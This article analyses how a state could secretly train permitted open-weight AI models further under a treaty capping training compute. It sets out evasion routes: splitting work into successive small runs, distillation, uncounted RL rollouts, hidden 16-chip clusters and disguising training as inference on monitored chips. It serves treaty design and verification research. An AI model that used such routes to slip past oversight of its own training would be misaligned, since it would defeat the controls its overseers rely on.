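# Covert post-training of permitted AI models under a treaty that limits compute

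## Base models, further training and treaty limits on compute

Covert post-training is the secret further training of an AI model that a treaty allows a state to keep, to give the model abilities the treaty is meant to prevent. The treaty is hypothetical, but several groups of researchers have proposed that states restrain advanced AI by capping the computation anyone may use to train a model and by inspecting the specialized chips used for training. Such a treaty would come too late to prevent the capable models that already exist. Many of these are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their weights, run them and modify them. A state could train one of these models further instead of building a new one, using far less computation than the original training took and perhaps few enough chips to hide.

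One of the two proposals that come up most often in this debate is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above a compute limit, sets a lower limit for post-training, and moves all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. People could keep using today's models during the halt, which might last for decades.

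The other proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released in July 2026. The group describes the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the US and China agree to a "verified slowdown" that delays superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two governments locate existing chips, move them to data centers that both can audit, and track new chips from the factory, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Training then continues under a ceiling that both sides raise together.

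### How developers train a model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer uses these weights to calculate how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow some input text. Training changes the weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the computer predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

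Post-training is any later training that changes the weights. Its simplest form is fine-tuning on examples, which repeats the pretraining procedure on a much smaller and more selective set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. The base model is the model that post-training starts from. Many researchers use that term only for a model that has had just pretraining. The wider sense is more useful for a treaty, because a state could just as well start from a model that its developer had already turned into a finished assistant.

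Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged. In low-rank adaptation, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, the trainer freezes these weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight table *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million numbers, the add-on consists of two thin tables, *B* with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The model calculates with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The trainer adjusts only the 262,144 numbers in *A* and *B*, 1/256 as many as in *W*. Most of the saving is in memory, because the computer keeps extra working data only for the numbers it is changing. The saving in arithmetic is smaller, since every example must still pass through the whole model. Even so, a trainer can manage with fewer chips, and the product is a small file kept alongside the unaltered base model.

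Inference means running a model to get outputs without changing its weights. Chatbots and AI agents use inference for every answer and action, so a treaty that leaves existing models in use has to permit inference on an enormous scale.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and the trainer changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL has become a standard way to improve a model's reasoning and its work with software and other tools. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which the Chinese company Meituan trained a model with about 500 billion parameters. The paper divides each step of RL into three stages.

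The model first generates rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at a task, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem or a long session of writing and running code. The system usually generates several rollouts for the same task, then scores them, for example by checking the final answer or running the code against tests.

Each training step ends with an update to the model's weights. In the method that Hu and colleagues take as representative, the trainer compares each rollout's score with the average for its group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two succeed and score 1 while six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences. Working versions also rescale the differences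 and limit how much one update can change the model. The trainer then sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next step starts from a slightly better model. A long run repeats this cycle many hundreds of times.

The first stage is ordinary inference. The machines hold a set of weights, receive prompts and return text, as they would for a paying customer. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on the language model, describes generation and training on two separate pools of chips. The generating pool ran vLLM, an open-source program that companies also use to serve models to the public. After each update, the trainers sent new weights to the generating machines, which paused briefly to load them and then resumed any unfinished rollouts. A rollout in such a system can begin under one version of the model and end under another, as happened in the chemistry project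 behind *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026). In Meituan's system, each rollout finishes under the weights it started with, so several versions of the model run side by side.

Generation also takes most of the time, 50 to 80 percent of a step according to Hu and colleagues. A model produces its tokens one after another, and for each token, moving data in and out of memory delays the chips more than calculation does. The longest one percent of rollouts can also be more than ten times the median length, and in the simplest design most of the machines stand idle until they finish. A large part of an RL run is therefore work that the treaty would allow anyway, and only the scoring, the weight update and the return of new weights distinguish the run from that work.

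### Counting training compute

The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations over the whole training process, as distinct from the speed of the computer in operations per second. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

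training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. About 2 of these go to making a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about 4 go to working out how to change the weights. Inference only involves making predictions, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

Under the rule, training a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the parameters in use. Scher and colleagues cite a similar figure, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025. Both figures exceed the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would prohibit training altogether.

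Heim and Koessler also show how to convert such totals into hardware requirements. One Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. Large runs commonly reach about 40 percent of that speed. At that rate, the example would occupy 4,000 A100s for nearly twelve weeks. The H100, a later Nvidia chip that MIRI's draft uses to measure computing capacity, does the same arithmetic about three times as fast.

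Post-training has historically used much less compute than pretraining. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent of the compute of pretraining, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. One percent of the compute in the example is 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 47 A100s could perform in ten weeks. These shares date from before developers began to use large amounts of compute for RL, so they are a poor guide to how much a leading company uses for post-training now, but they show how little hardware a modest amount of further training can take.

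### Why treaty proposals count training compute

Domestic regulators were the first to adopt training compute as a measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, from the planned model size and amount of data. A rule based on compute can therefore apply before the model exists, unlike a test of dangerous abilities. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check how much compute was used without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute is also hard to game, because with a given method, using less of it generally produces a weaker model.

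The same authors concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. It predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts its abilities, which predict the harm it could do, but each of these relationships is only approximate. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, which is why their draft restricts research as well as training.

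Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute. They argued that fine-tuning adds little to the total and that measuring it for every modified version of a model would be impractical. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, include fine-tuning in the total. The choice matters little for a threshold that decides which companies must file reports, but a treaty between rivals that limited only pretraining would leave covert post-training legal.

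Existing rules also depend on honest reporting. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of them includes an independent technical means of checking that a developer has disclosed its training runs or reported their compute accurately. Rival governments are unlikely to rely on such reports. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state could end up at a strategic disadvantage if it holds back while its competitor secretly does not, so it may refuse to hold back unless it can verify the other side's conduct. They divide verification into two tasks, confirming that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and establishing that no undeclared uses exist, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. An early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), combined the two by having a state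 prove which training runs it had carried out as part of showing that it had not carried out a forbidden one.

That kind of accounting works only if inspectors know where the chips are, which is plausible for large runs because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips that few companies make. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) accordingly lists computing power among the most promising places to check what AI developers do. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects much more political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

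The argument is strongest for very large projects, as its proponents often acknowledge. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months and deliberately exclude smaller activities. The example above, which uses 47 chips for ten weeks, falls far outside that scope. Even for projects within the scope, Baker and colleagues report that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

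### Diplomacy as of December 2026

No treaty limits training compute. Both MIRI and the AI Futures Project treat an agreement between the United States and China as the starting point, but the two countries have announced no such limit. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they agreed to hold a standing dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements. Both describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, though the US statement uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI".

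Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, which is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centers.

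Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work in practice. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

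Work on verification continues outside government. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 24 paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judged that some available mechanisms are more mature than others and that arrangements both countries could accept still need research and testing. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

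## What counts as covert post-training

Covert post-training occurs when a state secretly trains a permitted base model further, either by more than a treaty allows or to give it an ability the treaty forbids. A permitted base model is one that states may keep and use under the treaty, because it predates the treaty or because its developer kept within the limits. Secrecy distinguishes this violation from open breakout, in which a state abandons the treaty and trains whatever it likes without hiding it.

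MIRI's draft sets the permitted amount in numbers but deals with forbidden abilities only in passing.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

Article II of the draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also includes low-rank adaptation, because the numbers that method adds to the model are parameters too. Post-training means any training run that follows a model's pretraining.

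Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. States must also report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins, including its code, data and estimated compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the training site, and the trainer may use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need neither a report nor approval.

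Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Under these limits, a state could therefore train the 40-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on about 42 billion more tokens without telling anyone, and on about 420 billion with approval. Training on 420 billion tokens would use about 3 percent of the compute that produced the model.

An undeclared run therefore breaks the rules as soon as it passes 10^22 FLOP, even if inspectors would have approved it. Above 10^23 FLOP, even a declared run is illegal unless the treaty's technical body has exempted it, as it may for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe.

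A harmless purpose would be no defense, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. It allows other states to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, military force, so a dispute over how to count FLOP could have serious consequences.

Article I bars activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. For declared runs, the technical body can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could also check whether the training data target a dangerous task, such as automating AI research. Nobody checks runs below 10^22 FLOP, and a state that used one to make a model better at designing biological weapons would stay within Article IV. A treaty meant to prevent that would need a rule about the purpose of training as well as its amount.

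### Models that predate the treaty

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They see no feasible way to stop people from using these models, because developers have published the weights of many of them, but they think it is feasible to prevent large modifications. Under Article II, any form of training on a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training and is subject to the limit of 10^23 FLOP.

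A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train remains legal if it is old enough, and its owner may add another 10^23 FLOP with approval, but nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Unless training methods improve a great deal during the treaty, the strongest legal starting points for post-training will probably be old models.

### Improving a model without training it

Users can get better results from a model without post-training it by writing better prompts, connecting it to tools such as a search engine, or letting it reason longer before it answers. None of these changes the model's weights. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models explicitly excludes prompting and anything else that leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

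The line is clear, but it doesn't track ability well. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual optimum of inference compute can typically cut training compute by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They recommend that regulators consider inference compute when applying training thresholds.

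A treaty that permits enormous amounts of inference could hardly follow that advice in full. Scher and colleagues instead propose that the technical body watch for new prompting methods that make old models much better, and adjust the training limits if necessary. A state that reached a forbidden ability through prompting alone would defeat the treaty's aim without committing covert post-training.

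### How existing law counts fine-tuning

Executive Order 14110, the revoked US order with the 10^26 threshold, was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward the total. The biological threshold resembles a rule about a forbidden ability, but it probably would not have covered a general language model fine-tuned on such data, because most of the model's training data would still have been ordinary text.

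California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency and incident reporting, also applies above 10^26 FLOP. The law counts the compute of the original training run plus any compute the developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate limit for fine-tuning, as MIRI's draft does. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

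The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test at first. The EU has had the power to enforce providers' duties since August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

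The Commission chose a relative threshold because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat models of all sizes equally. MIRI's fixed cap allows about 420 billion tokens of further training for a model with 40 billion parameters, but only about 42 billion for one with 400 billion. A fixed cap suits a treaty better, since larger models are generally more capable and need less improvement to become dangerous.

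Pistillo and Villalobos propose a stricter relative rule, under which the United States would count fine-tuning toward its reporting threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They base the figure on evidence that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, when it reaches 14.4 percent of that compute.

For a base model trained with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the rules take effect at very different points:

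| Rule | Further training that triggers it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, monitoring limit | 10^22 FLOP (0.3% of the original) | Report and approval |
| MIRI's draft, post-training cap | 10^23 FLOP (3%) | Ban |
| Pistillo and Villalobos' proposal | 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP (15%) | Fine-tuning counts toward the reporting threshold |
| EU one-third rule | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP (33%) | Modifier takes on a provider's duties |
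| California's SB 53 | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP (27 times the original) | Transparency and incident reporting |

A treaty that borrowed the EU's rule would let a state add twelve times as much training to this model as MIRI's draft does.

### Successive runs and continued pretraining

The draft's limits apply to each training run, and Articles II and IV contain no rule for adding up successive runs. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. If each week's work counted as a new run, a developer could perform roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, five times the post-training cap, without having to report any of it. Inspectors could argue that fifty runs on the same weights form one computational process. The definition allows that reading, but rival governments would be unwise to rely on it.

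Existing law handles this better. SB 53 counts compute cumulatively. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after starting its main pretraining run as part of the same model's life, and expects the provider to track compute throughout. When a different company modifies the model, however, the Commission compares that company's contribution with the original model and has no rule for adding up the contributions of several companies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes defining a developer to include all organizations that formally cooperate on a model, so that partners could not stay under a threshold by dividing the work.

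A treaty could treat the whole state as one developer, but it would have to keep a separate compute total for each modified copy of a model, including the compute used on the earlier copies it came from. Otherwise, thousands of unrelated hobbyists who fine-tuned the same open-weight model would together use up a single allowance.

Continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes the original procedure on more text with no particular task in mind, raises a related problem. The draft clearly counts this as post-training if the model predates the treaty. If the model is newer, the developer might argue that pretraining had never finished and that the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP still applied. EU law avoids this ambiguity because it counts the original provider's later training toward the cumulative total and applies the one-third rule to anyone else's.

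The developer might also enlarge the model before training it further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute, and they want regulators to account for the saving. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. MIRI's draft doesn't specify when an enlarged model becomes a new one.

### Training on another model's outputs

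In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This can make the student more capable with little compute. MIRI's draft counts the compute used to train the student but has no provision for adding the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission expressly excludes the teacher's training from the student's total.

Casper and colleagues argue that such exclusions let developers report misleadingly low figures. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, leaving out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the "teacher" model from which it had learned. Casper and colleagues would count a teacher's compute unless the teacher was an open model that the developer had obtained free from someone else, since anyone can already use such a model's abilities. The compute would still count if the developer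 had itself released the teacher within the previous six months, so that a company could not publish a half-finished model and then treat it as free.

In a treaty, the exemption for open models would cover most permitted base models as well as teachers, and only the further training would count. Casper and colleagues recognize that modest further development can substantially change a highly capable model, but they leave regulators to decide how to handle such cases. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume a developer who builds on an existing model may need up to about ten times less compute. Inspectors could then count a distillation run of 10^22 FLOP as up to 10^23 FLOP, which is the post-training cap.

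The teacher also uses compute to produce the training examples. MIRI's draft lists data generation among the methods that need approval in runs above 10^22 FLOP, but leaves unclear whether the operations used to generate data count toward the limits. The Commission's cumulative total includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even for examples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

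### Rollouts in reinforcement learning

Rollouts are the hardest compute to account for, because generating them is inference but RL requires them. Suppose a state generates 800 billion tokens of rollouts with the 40-billion-parameter model and updates the weights on the best 200 billion. Generation takes 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the updates take 4.8 × 10^22, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The total of 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP exceeds MIRI's post-training cap, but the updates alone use less than half the cap.

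The draft most naturally covers both parts, since it defines a training run as a whole process and names reinforcement learning as an example. A state could still argue that only the updates optimize parameters, but an added sentence in the treaty would settle the matter.

The Commission's guidelines don't mention rollouts by name. Their rule on discarded synthetic data suggests that all 800 billion tokens would count toward the cumulative total that the Commission uses to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights, which arguably excludes rollouts. Both totals exclude the compute used to train a separate model to score the rollouts.

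Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a project uses in development, including failed branches and data preparation, but would exempt work that only reduces risks to society. Developers would have to submit itemized reports that an auditor could check. They also propose a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can replace machine-generated data with examples written by people, which are expensive but add no FLOP. A cost threshold would be hard to apply to a government that can hide spending in a military budget.

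A state that conceals a run will not report it, so inspectors who discovered the run would have to estimate its size from the chips it used, a method that the Commission accepts from providers. The estimate depends on the fraction of full speed that the chips achieved, which is easy to dispute. Twelve weeks on 16 H100s comes to about 1.15 × 10^23 FLOP at half of full speed, just above MIRI's cap, and to about 5.8 × 10^22 at a quarter. The state would have broken the draft's reporting rule in either case, since both estimates are well above the rule's threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

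## Why verification aimed at large training runs could miss it

Researchers have mostly designed verification to catch training runs far larger than 10^23 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a typical scheme. Inspectors locate a country's AI chips, rule out facilities too small for a large training run, and check that no such run is under way at the rest. Scher and Thiergart use pretraining compute as a stand-in for risk, and acknowledge that later agreements may have to focus on post-training or inference. A facility far too small to build a frontier model may still be large enough to train an existing one further, so inspectors who rule it out could miss covert post-training there.

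Limits based on a model's performance in pretraining have the same gap. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss alone would therefore leave post-training unrestricted.

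### The argument and its four premises

The argument that covert post-training defeats this kind of verification has four premises:

1. Many states and private users already hold capable base models.
2. Further training can give these models dangerous abilities for a small share of the compute that went into building them.
3. A state can do this training on hidden chips, or on monitored chips under cover of permitted work.
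4. The gain is large enough to matter to a state.

Covert post-training could escape verification aimed at large training runs and seriously harm the treaty only if four conditions hold. The state must already have a capable base model, because building one takes the kind of run that inspectors are looking for. Further training must take much less compute than pretraining, or it would need the same conspicuous data centers. Inspectors must be unable to find every chip and tell what it is doing, or even a small run would be risky for the state. The gain in capability must also be more than trivial, because otherwise missing the violation would do the treaty little harm.

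Capable base models are almost certainly widespread, and the newest are much stronger than the dozens that existed in mid-2025. In a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each (summarized in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An intelligence agency would clearly value this ability and might well want to improve it.

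However, the same result complicates the argument, because a state has less need to train a permitted model further if the model can already do something dangerous. A limit on training also comes too late to prevent that ability. Covert post-training therefore matters most for abilities that permitted models nearly have.

The argument can be answered in four ways, each by denying a different premise. The first is to cap compute with a safety margin, which would keep new permitted models too weak to be useful starting points but can't weaken models that people have already downloaded. The second is to build base models that resist modification, which would make further training expensive. The third is to check what monitored chips are doing, so that a state couldn't disguise covert training as permitted work. A state could still use hidden chips, so these checks have to be combined with a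 search for undeclared hardware. The fourth is that a state could cheat, but the violation would cost too much, or the advantage would fade too soon, to matter.

### How long the training would take

Scher and colleagues calculate how fast the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, could train. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so 16 of them running at half their rated speed would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 per second. They would reach the draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the general cap of 10^24 FLOP in two years.

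Scher and colleagues chose the size of the cluster so that someone with undeclared chips could feasibly pass the reporting threshold but would find it impractical to reach the general cap. The cluster would reach the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP, which lies between the two, in about 73 days, a short time for a government program. Using 8-bit numbers wouldn't reduce the compute counted toward the cap, because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

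Those figures suit fine-tuning on examples better than reinforcement learning (RL), because chips run well below their rated speed while generating rollouts. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for RL, measured against the rated speed for 16-bit numbers, which is half the 8-bit speed. On those assumptions, 16 H100s would take one to four years to perform 10^23 FLOP.

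| Training compute | 8-bit, 50% utilization | RL, 16-bit, 20% utilization | RL, 16-bit, 5% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 37 days | 5 months |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 1 year | 4 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 10 years | 40 years |

Even this range may be too narrow. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for RL in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At the appendix's figures, the 10^23 run would take between two and twenty years. Both ranges are assumptions made to estimate the costs of commercial models, and a team that cared mainly about speed on a small cluster might achieve higher utilization. Still, the assumed utilization changes the estimated duration far more than any other part of the calculation.

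A government that wanted results sooner would use more chips. To perform 10^23 FLOP of RL in three months at 5 to 20 percent utilization, it would need 65 to 260 H100s. These would cost $2 million to $8 million at the mid-2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16.

The final run is also only part of a training project. Developers first run experiments, generate data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. A covert project with similar proportions would need four to ten times the compute of its final run. If that run used 10^23 FLOP of RL, the whole project would occupy roughly 70 to 670 H100s for a year.

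That is probably closer to a high estimate than a central one. A state could copy published methods, and Denain and Wu note that a developer who learns from the leaders can skip much of the experimentation. Their percentages also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the ratio in FLOP is probably smaller. But 16 chips would be enough for a serious RL project only if nearly everything went right the first time.

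### How small the run is next to pretraining

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A post-training run at MIRI's cap would add about 3 percent to that.

The run uses a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the latest models. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times the post-training cap. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reports that The New York Times has since put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, or nearly 10,000 times the cap.

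Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls this low figure bad news for treaties that depend on verifying compute. Plan A, for example, would make new training methods public, assuming that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user replied that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, not all, and that the most capable ones probably used more.

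Secretly building such a model from scratch would still be a large undertaking. At the 15 to 35 percent utilization that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, 10^26 FLOP would take 9,000 to 21,000 H100s a year. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a project of that size, but not one that used a few hundred chips.

### Which clusters inspectors could find

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips, because such sites are large, draw a great deal of power, and often appear in public reports. They expect intelligence services could probably also find sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are informed guesses, since nobody has tested how well a government could hide chips from a treaty's inspectors.

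On this scale, the pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP is likely to be found. The cluster that performs 10^23 FLOP of RL in three months falls between "quite difficult" and "unclear". It would also be hard to see from outside because it would use little power. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At the same power per chip, the cluster's 260 H100s would draw about 0.4 megawatts.

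For small sites, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the government of the country where the chips are, which can require owners to report their clusters, examine sales records, interview technicians who build data centers, and investigate smuggling. These measures could work well against a company hiding chips from its own government, but in covert post-training the government itself is hiding them. Scher and colleagues concede that moving chips into declared facilities may not give enough assurance if a state deliberately undermines the process. Other states would then have to depend on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspicious site.

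China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would buy about 6,000 clusters of 16 H100s at MIRI's price. Chips evidently can cross a border without proper records, but outside analysts noticed the mismatch using public data, and treaty inspectors would have far more information.

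Hiding the chips also becomes harder as the required compute rises. If adding a dangerous ability took 10^24 FLOP of RL, a year-long project with the same proportion of experiments would need roughly 700 to 6,700 H100s. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a cluster near the top of that range. The argument that covert post-training could run on hidden chips is therefore strong for fine-tuning on examples and modest amounts of RL, but considerably weaker for anything larger.

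### MIRI's revised definition of a cluster

MIRI has already tightened its draft against one use of small clusters. The 2025 version measured a cluster only by its computing speed. It treated chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that a violator could secretly collect thousands of chips, split them among small sites that each stayed below the limit, and train one model across them over the internet. The draft prohibited this, but the owner of any one site could deny belonging to a network.

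A simulator of networks with many small sites extrapolates from published experiments on distributed training to predict how good a model such a network could train at scales that nobody has tried. Because of the results, MIRI added a second limit, so that a cluster must now be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s.

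The new limit matters for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s, so the old definition would have let someone keep 50 A100s at one unregistered site. If each has 80 gigabytes of memory, the new definition allows only 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. The violator would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician could report the violation, and inspectors who searched one site might find evidence of the others.

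Covert post-training can avoid most of these difficulties because it may need only one site. Sixteen H100s have exactly the permitted amount of memory, so the times in the table above stay the same. A single site also needs only a few staff and sends no suspicious traffic to other sites.

The memory limit restricts which models a single unregistered site could train in full. Conventional full training takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for about 80 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. But low-rank adaptation needs much less memory, so the limit is an obstacle to only some kinds of post-training.

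### Training on monitored chips

A state might not need hidden chips, because monitored data centers would still be serving existing models to the public and have enormous capacity. In December 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month (Lee, 2025). The New Carlisle site could in principle perform 10^23 FLOP in 12 to 48 minutes at the utilization that Denain and Wu assume for RL. In practice, RL proceeds step by step and can't use that many chips at once, but one thousandth of the site, or 700 H100-equivalents, could finish a run of that size in 8 to 33 days.

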